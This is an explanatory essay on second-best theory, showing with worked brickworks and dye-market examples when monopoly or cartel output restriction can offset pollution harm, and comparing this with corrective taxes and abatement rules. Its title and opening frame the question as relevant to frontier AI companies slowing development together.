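# When Monopolies and Cartels Reduce External Harm: Second-Best Theory and Its Application to Frontier AI

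## Market power, external harm and the theory of the second best

A monopoly is the only seller in a market. A cartel is a group of separate firms that agree to limit competition on output, price or another dimension. Both have market power, the ability to raise price above cost by selling less, and economists normally count the missing sales as a loss to society. That judgement can change if every unit sold also causes external harm (a "negative externality"), a cost that falls on people who neither buy nor sell the product. Fewer sales then mean less harm, and the reduction in harm may outweigh the loss from the missing sales. James Buchanan made this argument about monopoly in a 1969 paper. It is one application of the theory of the second best, which deals with the best achievable outcome when at least one condition for full efficiency cannot be met.

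The question now arises for AI because a few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and some of the damage those models might do would fall on people who neither make nor pay for them. In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies publicly backed slowing down. Competitors who slow down together would restrict output much as a cartel does.

### A brickworks and a laundry

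Suppose seven builders in a town each want one load of bricks. One would pay up to $95, the next up to $85, and so on in steps of $10 down to $35. These amounts make up the demand for bricks. Each load costs $40 to make, no matter how many are made. This unit cost includes an ordinary return on the money invested in the business.

With several brickworks in competition, any firm charging more than $40 loses its customers to a cheaper rival, so the price settles at $40 and six builders buy. The seventh doesn't buy, because a load is worth less to him than the $40 it costs to make. The first builder would have paid $95 and pays $40, a gain of $55. The gains of all six add up to a consumer surplus of $180, which is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they do pay. Profit, the sellers' takings minus their costs, is zero. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus profit minus external harm,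 so with no harm included yet, it is $180. No other number of loads would give a higher total.

If one owner controls all the kilns and has to charge everyone the same price, she can sell a fourth load only by cutting the price from $75 to $65. That load would bring in $25 more than it costs, but she would lose $10 on each of the three loads she could have sold at $75, leaving her $5 worse off. She therefore sells only three. Her profit is $105, and consumer surplus falls from $180 to $30. Of the $150 the builders lose, $105 goes to the owner, and this transfer leaves total welfare unchanged. Total welfare falls by the other $45, which is the amount by which the value of the three loads no longer produced exceeds their cost. The economist James Meade, in *The Building of the New Europe*, described the same incentive in a privatised national railway, whose owner can raise profit by running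 the network efficiently and also by running less of it.

Now suppose that making each load of bricks sends soot over a laundry next door, which spends $20 on rewashing. The full cost of a load is then $60, so the fifth and sixth builders, who value their loads at $55 and $45, are buying bricks worth less than they cost. Competing firms still sell to them because the price covers clay, fuel and labour but not the laundry's rewashing. A firm that voluntarily added $20 to its price would lose its customers to one that did not. Total welfare is $60 with six loads sold, and would be $80 with four.

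Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist whose 1920 book is the usual starting point on this subject, argued that a buyer and seller cannot fix the problem by changing their contract, because the damage falls on somebody else (Medema 2020, *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*). He looked to the state for taxes and restraints, and economists now call a tax that makes a firm bear the external harm it causes a Pigouvian or corrective tax. For about three decades after his book, economists did little with Pigou's idea. Melvin Reder discussed a smoky factory and a nearby laundry in 1947, but then assumed such effects away for the main part of his analysis (Medema 2020). Meade was an exception. He complained in 1945 that there could be "perfect competition all round and yet a misuse of resources", because firms did not pay for the damage their smoke did.

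| | Loads sold | Consumer surplus | Profit | Harm to the laundry | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no soot | 6 | $180 | $0 | $0 | $180 |
| Monopoly, no soot | 3 | $30 | $105 | $0 | $135 |
| Competition, soot | 6 | $180 | $0 | $120 | $60 |
| Monopoly, soot | 3 | $30 | $105 | $60 | $75 |

In the last row, the monopolist cares no more about the laundry than the competing firms did, and she makes one load too few. But this reduces welfare by less than the two extra loads made under competition. Breaking up her business to restore competition would therefore cut total welfare from $75 to $60. The builders would gain $150, but the owner would lose $105 and the laundry $60.

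### The theorem of 1956

The usual case for competition rests on the first theorem of welfare economics, which states that an economy made up entirely of competitive markets allocates resources efficiently. An allocation is efficient if no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. The proof requires many conditions to hold in every market at once. *Antitrust beyond Competition* (Hammer 2000), an article on how competition law might treat cases like the brickworks, names several: buyers and sellers act independently, buyers know all the relevant prices and qualities, resources move freely between uses, and nobody's production or consumption affects third parties. If a single condition fails in a single market, the remedy is to repair it, but that advice no longer holds when there are two failures.

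*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) shows that when something prevents one of the conditions for full efficiency from holding, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) illustrates this with a chocolate cake recipe. A cook who has no chocolate should not follow the rest of the recipe, and would do better to bake something else or go to the bakery.

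Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster were young economists at the London School of Economics who had noticed that colleagues working on customs unions and on taxation kept rediscovering the same result in different forms. They wrote their article quickly, and the printed version had mistakes in its proofs. Gradoz reports that each man later used a corrected version from 1973 when he reprinted the article in his collected papers.

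A corollary of the theorem is that counting how many of the conditions each imperfect situation meets does not show which situation is better. Lipsey and Lancaster denied that a situation meeting more of the conditions, but not all, "is necessarily, or is even likely to be, superior" to one meeting fewer. The sooty monopoly violates two conditions, because it charges a price above cost and does not pay for the harm it causes. The sooty competitive market violates only the second, yet produces a worse result. If the soot damage falls to $5 a load, however, competition produces the better result, $150 to $120. The number of violations in each market is the same as before, so ranking the two markets requires knowing the dollar amounts.

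None of this is an argument for monopoly. According to Lipsey and Lancaster, there is no general rule for the direction or size of the departures that one failure makes desirable elsewhere. One of their examples is a state-owned industry in an economy with a monopoly that nobody can remove. The monopoly produces too little, so the remaining industries, taken together, produce too much. If the state industry prices at cost, as competitive firms would, it produces too much relative to the monopoly. If it raises its price as a monopolist would, it narrows that gap, but the competitive industries then produce too much relative to both. In their simple model, the state industry should price above cost but below the monopoly price.

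### One market or the whole economy

Anyone with the figures can settle the brickworks case by arithmetic. The state industry case is harder because the answer depends on how three sets of firms draw customers and resources away from one another. Hammer bases his approach on this difference. When market power and external harm occur in the same market, the analyst needs to know the demand for one product, its cost and the damage it does, and can hold the rest of the economy constant. Courts already study markets this way when they judge mergers. He argues that if their tools are too weak to weigh market power against pollution, they are also too weak for much of ordinary competition law.

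Such a calculation is seldom possible when the failures are in different markets. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, restates an example from the original article. With familiar goods, the example is a country that makes bread, imports cheese and wine, and has a fixed duty on cheese, which makes people eat too little of it. The best duty on wine then depends on what people consume it with, and is zero, as the textbook rule of free trade recommends, only by coincidence. If people take wine with cheese, the government should subsidise wine, because cheaper wine leads them to buy more cheese. If they take it with bread, the duty on wine should be higher than the duty on cheese. If wine competes with both, the best duty lies between zero and the duty on cheese.

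That economy has three goods and one kind of failure. Lipsey lists nine kinds that real economies contain even when technology is not changing, including firms that set their own prices, badly informed buyers, government rules, and both good and bad external effects. No existing model includes most of them, so nobody can work out the best economy-wide setting for even one. When technology is changing and firms are searching for new products under real uncertainty, Lipsey argues, economists cannot even define the efficient allocation, because nobody knows in advance which choices will produce the best results.

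Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that assessing second-best effects is less work than it seems, because a small policy change matters only where the activities it affects overlap with activities that are already seriously distorted, and he thought the overlap was modest. But Lipsey put the distorted share of the economy at close to 100 per cent. He added that how far a given policy's effects spread has to be judged from the evidence in each case.

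Hammer also admits that one market cannot be cleanly separated from others. Suppose that builders who will not pay the monopolist's price switch to concrete blocks from a plant dirtier than the kilns. An analysis of bricks alone would show a gain even though the town was worse off. Following the economist Oliver Williamson, Hammer proposes drawing the boundary of the market widely enough to include strong connections of this sort and ignoring the weak ones. That is sensible, but the result may then depend heavily on where the analyst draws the boundary. Lipsey is more cautious about what such analysis can achieve. His examples of useful work mostly have a narrow aim, such as cutting noxious emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost, so the economist does not have to add up the welfare of a whole society.

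The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in 1977 that a government that cannot tell which way the connections run should follow the ordinary efficiency rules anyway. He assumed that welfare falls more and more steeply as a policy moves away from its best setting. A step in the wrong direction then lowers welfare more than an equal step in the right direction raises it, so a government that is guessing should not depart from the rule. Lipsey, in *Generality versus Context Specificity*, replied that the same reasoning supports keeping whatever policy is already in place. Real governments do not start from a world in which all the other rules hold. In his example with three goods and a fixed tax of 10 per cent on one of them, the best tax on a second good is 4.8 per cent. Abolishing an existing tax on that second good, as the ordinary rule recommends, lowers welfare unless the tax was above 9.8 per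 cent.

Some critics would drop the theory altogether. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay that first appeared in the *Cato Journal*, argues that the theory may serve for blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of real public issues. Lipsey is nearly as sceptical about economy-wide optima, but he rejects the related charge that second-best reasoning can justify almost any intervention. He starts from a presumption in favour of competitive markets because they coordinate economic activity well compared with the known alternatives. He applies this presumption to private firms as well as governments, and considers conduct that restrains competition undesirable unless there are very good reasons for it. By that standard, anyone defending a monopoly or a cartel has to show how large the external harm is and how much of it the restriction would prevent.

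## How a monopolist's restriction can offset an external harm

The economist James Buchanan made the argument in his 1969 paper *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure*. He held that a Pigouvian tax covering the whole of the external harm was appropriate only in "situations of competition". According to *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, on the website Microeconomic Insights, his reason was that a concentrated industry already produces less than is best for society, so a further cut can cost buyers and sellers more than the avoided pollution is worth.

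Buchanan may not have been the first to notice that market power can undo the overproduction that external harm causes, although *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, a 2024 study of the oil market by Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, credits him with this. Bolwig's *A Survey of the Economic Theory of Pollution* (1971) points to a similar argument in a 1964 footnote by the economist Stanislaw Wellisz.

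Buchanan's premise, that a polluting monopolist produces too little, is true only if the pollution is mild enough. If it is severe, even a monopolist produces too much. A simple model shows how severe the pollution must be for this to happen, and when a monopoly is still better than competition even though its output is not the best one.

### A market with straight-line demand

Suppose that dye works along a river sell dye by the barrel. Each barrel costs c dollars to make, however many the works produce, and the waste from it does h dollars of damage to people downstream. Buyers differ in what they will pay. To sell Q barrels in total, the works have to charge a price of

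P = a − bQ

where a is the price at which the keenest buyer gives up and b is the amount by which the price must fall to sell one more barrel. Let M stand for a − c, the gap between the most that anyone would pay and the cost of production. In the example that follows, a is $100, b is $1 and c is $20, so M is $80.

Competition drives the price down to $20, and buyers take 80 barrels, or M/b in general. A monopolist selling Q barrels earns M − bQ on each, so her profit in the example is (80 − Q) × Q. Two numbers that add up to 80 have their largest product when they are equal, so she sells 40 barrels at $60 each. In general she sells M/(2b), half the competitive quantity, and her price exceeds cost by M/2. As with the bricks, the damage to others affects neither the competitive outcome nor the monopolist's.

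The best output for society does depend on the damage. A barrel is worth making if its buyer values it at more than c + h, which is true of (M − h)/b barrels. With damage of $30 a barrel, that is 50 barrels. If h is as large as M, no buyer values a barrel at more than its full cost, so the best output is zero. Barrels beyond the best output are worth less than their full cost, like the fifth and sixth loads of bricks. *A Pricing Mechanism to Jointly Mitigate Market Power and Environmental Externalities* (2021) finds the same for the last units of power that competing generators supply in a model of an electricity market.

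To rank monopoly against competition, we need the total welfare from any output Q. The first barrel is worth about a to its buyer and the last is worth a − bQ, so the average is a − bQ/2. Subtracting the cost and the damage and multiplying by the number of barrels gives

Total welfare = Q × (M − h − bQ/2)

This total rises until output reaches (M − h)/b, then falls symmetrically. Producing d barrels more or less than the best output lowers the total by bd²/2, so the better of two market structures is the one whose output is closer to the best.

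Competing firms always produce h/b too much. With damage of $10 a barrel, they make 10 barrels too many and the monopolist makes 30 too few, so competition is better. With damage of $30, they make 30 too many and she makes 10 too few, so monopoly is better. The two are equally good when h is M/4, which is $20 here, and monopoly is better at any higher level of damage. At M/2, or $40, the monopolist produces the best amount. Above that she produces too much, though less than competing firms would.

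An industry can also do more damage than it is worth. Total welfare falls as fast past the best level of output as it rose before it, so it returns to zero when output is twice that level. Competitive output is twice the best level when h is M/2, and monopoly output is twice the best level when h is 3M/4, or $60.

| Damage per barrel | Best output | Total welfare, competition (80 barrels) | Total welfare, monopoly (40 barrels) | Total welfare, best output |
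|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70 | $2,400 | $2,000 | $2,450 |
| $20 | 60 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,800 |
| $30 | 50 | $800 | $1,200 | $1,250 |
| $40 | 40 | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| $70 | 10 | −$2,400 | −$400 | $50 |
| $90 | 0 | −$4,000 | −$1,200 | $0 |

The monopoly's advantage over competition keeps growing as the damage increases, from $400 when damage is $30 a barrel to $2,000 when it is $70. But at $70, a ban on dye would be better than her monopoly, and an output of 10 barrels would be better still. A large advantage over competition is therefore a poor guide to whether monopoly is a good outcome.

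The match at $40 is also a coincidence. The monopolist chooses 40 barrels because of what buyers will pay, regardless of how much harm the waste does. She would still produce 40 if a new treatment plant downstream halved the damage or a new town doubled it.

Hammer describes a range of prices above the ideal one at which society is still better off than at the competitive price. In the dye market, the ideal price is c + h. Prices equally far above and below it reduce welfare by the same amount, so the price can rise to c + 2h before welfare falls back to its competitive level. With damage of $30, any price between $20 and $80 is better than the competitive price, and the monopolist's $60 is well within that range. With damage of $10, the range ends at $40, and her price is above it.

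### Buyers, sellers and people downstream

When damage is $30 a barrel, replacing competition with monopoly raises the total by $400. Consumer surplus falls from $3,200 to $800, so dye buyers lose $2,400. The owner gains $1,600 in profit, and damage to people downstream falls by half, a gain of $1,200. The owner and the people downstream could together compensate the buyers in full and have $400 left over, but nothing in the market makes them do it.

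In symbols, buyers lose 3M²/8b, the seller gains M²/4b and people downstream gain hM/2b. Only the last depends on the damage. People downstream benefit from the monopoly in every case, even when it makes society worse off. With damage of $10, they gain $400 while total welfare falls by $400. Asker and colleagues open their paper with a saying often attributed to Milton Friedman, "The monopolist is the environmentalist's best friend". The saying is right about pollution, but someone who also cares about buyers has to add up all three effects.

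The result also leans heavily on counting the owner's profit as a social gain. Some people would not count it, perhaps because the owner is already rich or lives abroad. Then the $1,600 drops out, and monopoly beats competition only if people downstream gain more than buyers lose. That requires h to exceed 3M/4, or $60 a barrel, which is the same point at which the monopolist's output becomes worse than no output at all if her profit does count. So for anyone who gives profit no weight, there is no level of damage at which monopoly is the best of the three options of competition, monopoly and a ban. Below $60 competition is better than monopoly, and above it a ban is better than both. (A ban in fact overtakes competition well before $60, at $40, since buyers' surplus under competition is then no larger than the damage.)

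Hammer discusses a different way of putting buyers first, which is to ask what price they are entitled to. If they are entitled to dye at its private cost of $20, every price rise wrongs them and no offset can justify a monopoly. If they are entitled only to a price that also covers the $30 of damage, a rise from $20 to $50 does not wrong them, but a rise from $50 to $60 does. On this second view, a monopolist could raise her price to the ideal level of $50 but no further, even though total welfare is higher at $60 than under competition.

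The second entitlement seems easier to defend, because at $20 buyers get cheap dye partly at the expense of people downstream. But that doesn't mean the monopolist should get the money. At $60, she collects $40 per barrel above her costs, while people downstream still bear $30 of damage per barrel and receive no compensation.

### The best number of firms

Most industries with market power have several firms. The standard model of such industries goes back to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 assumed that each firm chooses its output while taking the others' output as given, and that the price then adjusts until everything sells.

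A firm selling q barrels earns P − c on one more, but the extra barrel lowers the price by b on the q it already sells. It therefore expands until P − c equals bq. It ignores the revenue its rivals lose from the lower price, so several firms together sell more than a monopolist would. With n identical firms, each sells M/((n + 1)b), and the gap between price and cost is M/(n + 1). The gap is M/2 under monopoly and shrinks towards zero as n grows, while output approaches the competitive level.

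Output is best for society when the gap between price and cost equals the damage, because buyers then pay the full cost of each barrel. Setting M/(n + 1) equal to h gives the best number of firms:

n = M/h − 1

With damage of $20, the best number of firms is 80/20 − 1, or three. With damage of $10 it is seven, and with damage of $40 it is one. At $30 the formula gives 1.67, but the number of firms must be whole, and two is better than one.

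| Firms | Barrels sold | Price | Total welfare, damage $10 | Total welfare, damage $20 | Total welfare, damage $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $60 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 53.3 | $46.67 | $2,311 | $1,778 | $1,244 |
| 3 | 60 | $40 | $2,400 | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| 4 | 64 | $36 | $2,432 | $1,792 | $1,152 |
| 7 | 70 | $30 | $2,450 | $1,750 | $1,050 |
| Very many | 80 | $20 | $2,400 | $1,600 | $800 |

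At damage of $20, monopoly and perfect competition do equally well, and any number of firms in between does better. The exact number hardly matters, since two to seven firms all come within $50 of the maximum. Someone who compared only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that market structure makes no difference in this industry.

The results in the table also weaken the case for some mergers. Hammer illustrates the offset with two polluting companies that merge into a monopoly. That merger should be compared with the two-firm market before it, in which the firms already held back some output. In the dye market, monopoly yields higher welfare than perfect competition once the damage exceeds $20, but a merger of the last two firms raises welfare only if the damage exceeds 5M/12, or about $33. With damage of $30, welfare is $400 higher under monopoly than under perfect competition, yet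 the merger lowers welfare by $44. Defending a merger by comparing monopoly with a perfectly competitive market that did not exist beforehand makes the merger look better than it is.

How firms compete matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the dye works sell identical dye, can supply any amount, and choose prices instead of quantities. Two firms are then enough to drive the price down to cost, because each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. Output jumps from 40 barrels with one firm to 80 with two, so no number of firms produces the 60 barrels that would be best when damage is $20. Requate's *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (2005) surveys research on pollution under price and quantity competition, and under other kinds in which products differ or new firms can enter freely.

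The quantity-setting version suits some industries better than others. Chen and Karney (2025) use it for energy in *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination*. They point out that it gives the same result as a model in which firms first build capacity and then compete on price, which is a fair description of power stations and oil refineries. They also treat n as an index of how competitive a market is, which need not equal the number of firms. On that reading, n = 3 describes a market with the same markup over cost as one with three Cournot firms, however many firms it actually contains.

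A more serious gap in the formula is that nobody chooses n. Profits attract new firms, and something has to keep them out. Suppose each dye works costs $300 to keep open, however much it sells. Three works earn $400 each before that expense, so they stay in business. A fourth would reduce earnings to $256 each, less than the cost of staying open, so entry stops at three, the number the formula gives for damage of $20. But keeping the works open is also a cost to society. After subtracting that cost, total welfare is $900 with three works, $1,178 with two and $1,300 with one, so the best number is now one. The rule M/h − 1 holds only if firms cost nothing to keep open, and in that case nothing in the model stops more from entering.

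### Curved demand and different prices

The thresholds M/4, M/2 and 3M/4 depend on demand being a straight line. Two underlying rules hold for demand of any shape, as long as cost and damage per barrel are constant. A monopolist produces the best amount if the gap between her price and her cost equals the damage per barrel. Monopoly beats competition if the damage per barrel exceeds the average net value (value to the buyer minus cost) of the barrels that she doesn't produce but competing firms would. With a straight demand line, net value falls evenly across those barrels from M/2, the gap between her price and her cost, to zero, so the average is M/4.

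The results change if demand is curved. Suppose that competing works still sell 80 barrels at $20, but that each 1 per cent rise in price now reduces sales by about 2 per cent, whatever the starting price. A monopolist would then charge $40 and sell 20 barrels, cutting output by three-quarters, whereas the earlier monopolist cut it by half. The barrels she doesn't make have an average net value of only $6.67, so monopoly is better than competition once the damage per barrel exceeds $6.67, a third of the earlier figure. With damage of $20 a barrel, the best number of firms is now one instead of three. The best output is never zero, however great the damage, because with this kind of demand someone will buy a little dye at any price.

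At the competitive price, the two markets have the same sales, cost and damage. They differ in how buyers would respond to prices far from that one, which an observer of a competitive market has had no chance to see.

The demand line may also move if a monopolist spends her profits on advertising to sell more of the harmful product. A small works that paid to persuade people to use more dye would see most of the new sales go to its rivals, while a monopolist would get all of them. Hammer considers the possibility of such advertising, but his view that any worthwhile advertising would already have happened under competition is therefore doubtful for a product like dye. If advertising raised what every buyer would pay by $40, the monopolist would sell 60 barrels instead of 40, which would undo half of her restriction.

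So far we have assumed that the monopolist charges everyone the same price, which is why she restricts output. If she could charge each buyer the most he would pay, she would sell to everyone willing to pay more than $20. Output would return to 80 barrels, and the damage would return to its competitive level. She would take the entire $3,200 of surplus, and people downstream would be no better off than under competition.

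Sellers can rarely do this completely, but many can charge different groups of customers different prices. Chen and Karney report that American households paid about 90 per cent more for electricity than industrial users in 2019, and they attribute part of the difference to market power and the rest to the cost of delivering electricity to homes. If demand is linear and the monopolist would serve every group anyway, charging separate prices leaves total output the same as under a single price, because each group buys half of what it would have bought at cost. The restriction still offsets the external harm, although some units now go to people who value them less than others who went without. But if a single price would have shut out a whole group, separate prices can bring that group into the market, which raises output and damage.

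### Costs that differ or rise

If the cost of a barrel rises with output, M no longer equals the external harm at which the monopolist's output is best, but the gap between her price and the cost of her last barrel still does. The course notes *Monopoly + Negative Externalities* work through a case in which the price is 100 − Q and the Qth unit costs 10 + Q to make. Competing firms sell 45 units. A monopolist sells 30 at a price of $70, and her last unit costs $40, so her output is best when the external harm is $30 a unit. Half the distance between the highest price and the lowest cost, the measure used for the dye market, would wrongly give $45.

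When firms have unequal costs, welfare depends on who produces the output as well as on the total. Suppose one dye works makes a barrel for $20 and its only rival needs $40. Under Cournot competition, the low-cost works sells 33.3 barrels and the high-cost one 13.3. Making those 46.7 barrels costs $267 more than it would if the low-cost works made them all. The high-cost works survives because its rival holds back output to keep the price up, so this waste is a direct result of market power, and counting the firms does not reveal it. Who produces also matters for pollution if one works is dirtier than another. A restriction by the cleaner works may then shift sales to the dirtier one, as happens to some extent in oil, the main case that economists have measured.

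The electricity study's simplest case, with one location and no transmission lines, has a single ideal price only because pollution in that case depends on total generation alone.

### Damage that rises with output

A river can often dilute a little waste safely, but not a lot. Suppose the first barrel does almost no damage and each further barrel does g dollars more damage than the one before. The best output is then M/(b + g), which is never zero because the first barrels are nearly harmless. Monopoly beats competition if g is more than a third of b, and it gives the best output if g equals b.

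In the dye market, let g be $1, so that the 40th barrel does $40 of damage and the 80th does $80. Competing works would do $3,200 of damage in total, the same as in the earlier case, where every barrel did $40. In both cases, total welfare under competition is zero and the best output is 40 barrels. But monopoly raises welfare to $1,600 when damage per barrel rises with output, and only to $800 when it is constant. Halving output removes half the total damage when every barrel is equally harmful, but three-quarters when damage per barrel rises, because the barrels no longer made are then the most harmful ones.

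Rising damage also changes the best number of firms, to b/g, which does not depend on M. With constant damage, the best number rises when buyers will pay more. If the most any buyer would pay is $180 instead of $100, the best number at damage of $20 a barrel goes from three to seven, because more of the barrels that a few firms would leave unmade are now worth their full cost.

In other cases, most of the damage can come from the first barrels. Suppose the waste flows into a small lake, and the waste from making the first barrel kills all the fish. The damage is then the same at 40 barrels as at 80. Moving from competition to monopoly therefore lowers total welfare by $800, just as it would if the dye were harmless, however much the fish were worth. The fish would survive only if no dye were made, and a monopolist who can sell dye at a profit will not stop making it.

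## Why pricing the harm does better than restricting output

Buchanan warned that a corrective tax on a monopolist can reduce welfare. In the dye market with straight-line demand and damage of $30 a barrel, a monopolist makes 40 barrels when 50 would be best. A corrective tax of $30 raises her cost from $20 to $50 a barrel, so she cuts output to 25 barrels, and total welfare falls from $1,200 to $937.50. The same tax on competing dye works would cut their output from 80 barrels to 50 and raise welfare from $800 to $1,250, the highest possible total.

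The tax can still help if the harm is severe. If each barrel does $60 of harm, the harm from the monopolist's 40 barrels equals their net benefit, so welfare is zero. A $60 tax makes her cut output to 10 barrels, which raises welfare to $150. In this market, taxing a monopolist for the full harm raises welfare if h is more than two-thirds of M, or about $53, and lowers it if h is less.

### The right tax for a monopolist

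Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, recount how economists followed up Buchanan's point. In 1976 Asch and Seneca worked out when a tax equal to the harm helps and when it hurts, assuming straight-line demand and costs. Misiolek found the best tax for that case in 1980. A rule for demand of any shape came in the same year from Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*. When every barrel does the same damage, the rule is

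t = h − P/ε

Here P is the price at the best output, and ε is the elasticity of demand there, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. A monopolist expands until the revenue from one more barrel just covers its cost, c, plus any tax. That revenue is P − P/ε, because she has to lower the price on all her other barrels to sell it. Output is best where P equals c + h, and she stops there only if the tax is h − P/ε.

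In the dye market, P/ε at the best output equals M − h, so the rule becomes t = 2h − M. If damage is $60 a barrel, the best tax is $40. If damage is $40, the best tax is zero because her output is already right. If damage is $30, the best tax is minus $20, so the government should pay her $20 a barrel even though the dye pollutes the river.

Such a subsidy would be hard to defend in public. It would cost the government $1,000 and raise total welfare by $50. The owner's profit would rise from $1,600 to $2,500, and people downstream would suffer $300 more damage. If raising the $1,000 through other taxes harmed the economy by more than 5 cents per dollar, the subsidy would not be worth paying. Chen and Karney also point out that an environmental regulator may have authority over the pollution but not over the monopolist's output.

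The regulator would also need more information to tax a monopolist correctly. The right tax on competing works is $30 whatever buyers are willing to pay, but for a monopolist it also depends on the shape of demand, which the regulator cannot learn from sales under competition. With the curved demand considered earlier, whose elasticity is always 2, Barnett's rule gives a tax of $5 instead of a subsidy of $20.

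### Making each barrel less harmful

In the dye example so far, the only way to reduce the damage has been to make less dye. Many real polluters can also change how they produce. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott criticised Pigou and later writers for proposing a tax on a factory's product when its smoke caused the harm. He argued that, except under restrictive conditions, the tax should fall on the smoke.

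Suppose a dye works can treat its waste, and that cutting the damage by e dollars a barrel costs e²/20 dollars a barrel. Cutting the damage by $2 costs 20 cents, but cutting it by $20 costs $20. Each further dollar of reduction costs e/10 dollars, so treatment is worth extending until e is 10, where preventing another dollar of damage costs a dollar. Treatment then costs $5 a barrel and leaves $20 of damage, so the full cost of a barrel falls from $50 to $45.

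If all the damage falls on people downstream and nobody makes the factory pay for it, neither a monopolist nor competing firms will spend anything on treating the waste. A monopolist produces fewer barrels than competing firms would, but each barrel causes as much pollution.

If the government instead charges a dollar for each dollar of damage, competing works cut the damage by $10 a barrel, because up to that point treatment costs less than the charge. They then pay $20 a barrel for the damage that remains. The price settles at $45, and buyers take 55 barrels. Total welfare is $1,512.50, compared with $1,200 under the untaxed monopoly and $1,250 under a perfectly chosen limit on output.

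Under the charge, buyers get 15 more barrels than the monopolist would sell them, yet total damage is $1,100 instead of $1,200. The charge raises $1,100, enough to compensate everyone downstream in full. The charge does better even when damage is $40 a barrel, the level at which the monopolist's output would be exactly right if treatment were impossible. Welfare is then $800 under the monopoly and $1,012.50 with competing works under the charge.

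| Damage of $30 a barrel before treatment | Barrels sold | Price | Damage per barrel | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no policy | 80 | $20 | $30 | $800 |
| Monopoly, no policy | 40 | $60 | $30 | $1,200 |
| Best limit on output | 50 | $50 | $30 | $1,250 |
| Competition, rule requiring treatment | 75 | $25 | $20 | $1,312.50 |
| Monopoly, rule requiring treatment | 37.5 | $62.50 | $20 | $1,359 |
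| Competition, full charge on damage | 55 | $45 | $20 | $1,512.50 |
| Monopoly, full charge on damage | 27.5 | $72.50 | $20 | $1,134 |

A rule that makes every dye works cut its damage by $10 a barrel also does better than the ideal output limit, though not as well as a charge on competing firms. Under the rule, the works pay for treatment but not for the remaining $20 of damage, so their dye is still too cheap. Rasmusen's *Externalities* (2016) gives a similar example. Newsprint mills sell 100 units at a price of 3, and each unit does damage of 1. The government could limit them to 80 units, or require devices that remove all the pollution for 0.50 a unit, which would reduce sales only to 90. If demand is a straight line through these points, total welfare is 150 with no policy, 160 with the limit and 202.5 with the devices. Rasmusen adds that an output limit gives firms no reason to pollute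 less per unit or to develop equipment for doing so.

The last row of the table shows that Buchanan's problem remains even when firms can clean up. Charging the monopolist for all her damage lowers welfare from $1,200 to $1,134, because she cuts output from 40 barrels to 27.5. In her case, the rule is much better than the charge, because it makes production just as clean but adds $5 to the cost of a barrel instead of $25.

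Barnett's analysis also allows for treatment, in which case the charge on a monopolist should fall short of the damage by an amount that depends on how much useful output she gives up for each unit of damage removed. In the dye market, the best charge is about 34 cents per dollar of damage, which yields welfare of about $1,240. A government that could also subsidise output would do better to charge her for the full damage and pay her $55 a barrel, since she would then make 55 clean barrels. Welfare could then reach $1,512.50, the same as under competition, because the government would have one instrument for each of the two failures.

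Using a model of the American energy sector, Chen and Karney compared a tax on emissions with a combined tax and subsidy that cut emissions by the same amount. The combined policy raised welfare more, but it reduced energy firms' profits, while the tax alone increased them. Firms with market power would therefore favour the less efficient policy.

The gain from a full charge on damage depends on how close an industry is to monopoly. In the dye market, the charge raises welfare from $1,244 to $1,344 with two Cournot firms, and from $1,152 to $1,452 with four. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann estimated in 1984, using representative figures, that the loss from reduced output would usually be small compared with the gain from less pollution, so regulators could reasonably ignore market power when setting the tax. That seems a fair rule for many industries, though perhaps not for those like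 cement, where a few plants serve each region.

Real charges are also imperfect, because inspectors miss some of the waste or the law compensates only some of the victims. But a charge doesn't have to be very accurate for competition to do better than an untaxed monopoly. If competing works pay only 30 cents for each dollar of damage, they cut the damage by $3 a barrel and total welfare is $1,202, slightly above the untaxed monopoly's $1,200. Total welfare would be higher still, at $1,239, if a monopoly paid the same charge. Once the charge passes about 34 cents, competition produces more welfare than a monopoly that also pays it. At 50 cents, the totals are $1,366 under competition and $1,232 under monopoly.

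### When firms pay for safety anyway

The assumption that firms spend nothing on safety holds only when the harm is wholly external, but many dangerous products also threaten their buyers. If every dye buyer would pay an extra 30 cents for each dollar of damage prevented, both competing firms and a monopolist would reduce the damage by $3 a barrel, because customers would cover the cost.

Sellers gain more from offering higher quality when buyers can observe it. *Price Versus Quantity* (Metrick and Zeckhauser, 1996) shows that if production costs are constant and buyers know each producer's quality, the higher-quality producer can both charge more and sell more.

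Buyers often cannot judge quality until after they have paid, and high prices may help when they can't. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm will deliver the quality it promised only if it would lose something by cheating. A seller who earns nothing above her costs loses nothing when disappointed customers leave, so in their model the price has to exceed average cost for the promise to be believable. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?* builds on this model.

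This is an argument for some market power, but a firm's fear for its reputation protects buyers much better than outsiders. People downstream aren't customers, so they can't punish the firm by taking their business elsewhere. They benefit only if someone else, such as a buyer, an investor or a licensing authority, punishes it for them. If the town would revoke a works' licence after a serious spill, the monopolist would stand to lose $1,600 of profit in every period, while competing works would stand to lose only an ordinary return. She would therefore take more care than they would. But the most she could lose is the value of her business, so any harm beyond that would not lead her to take more care.

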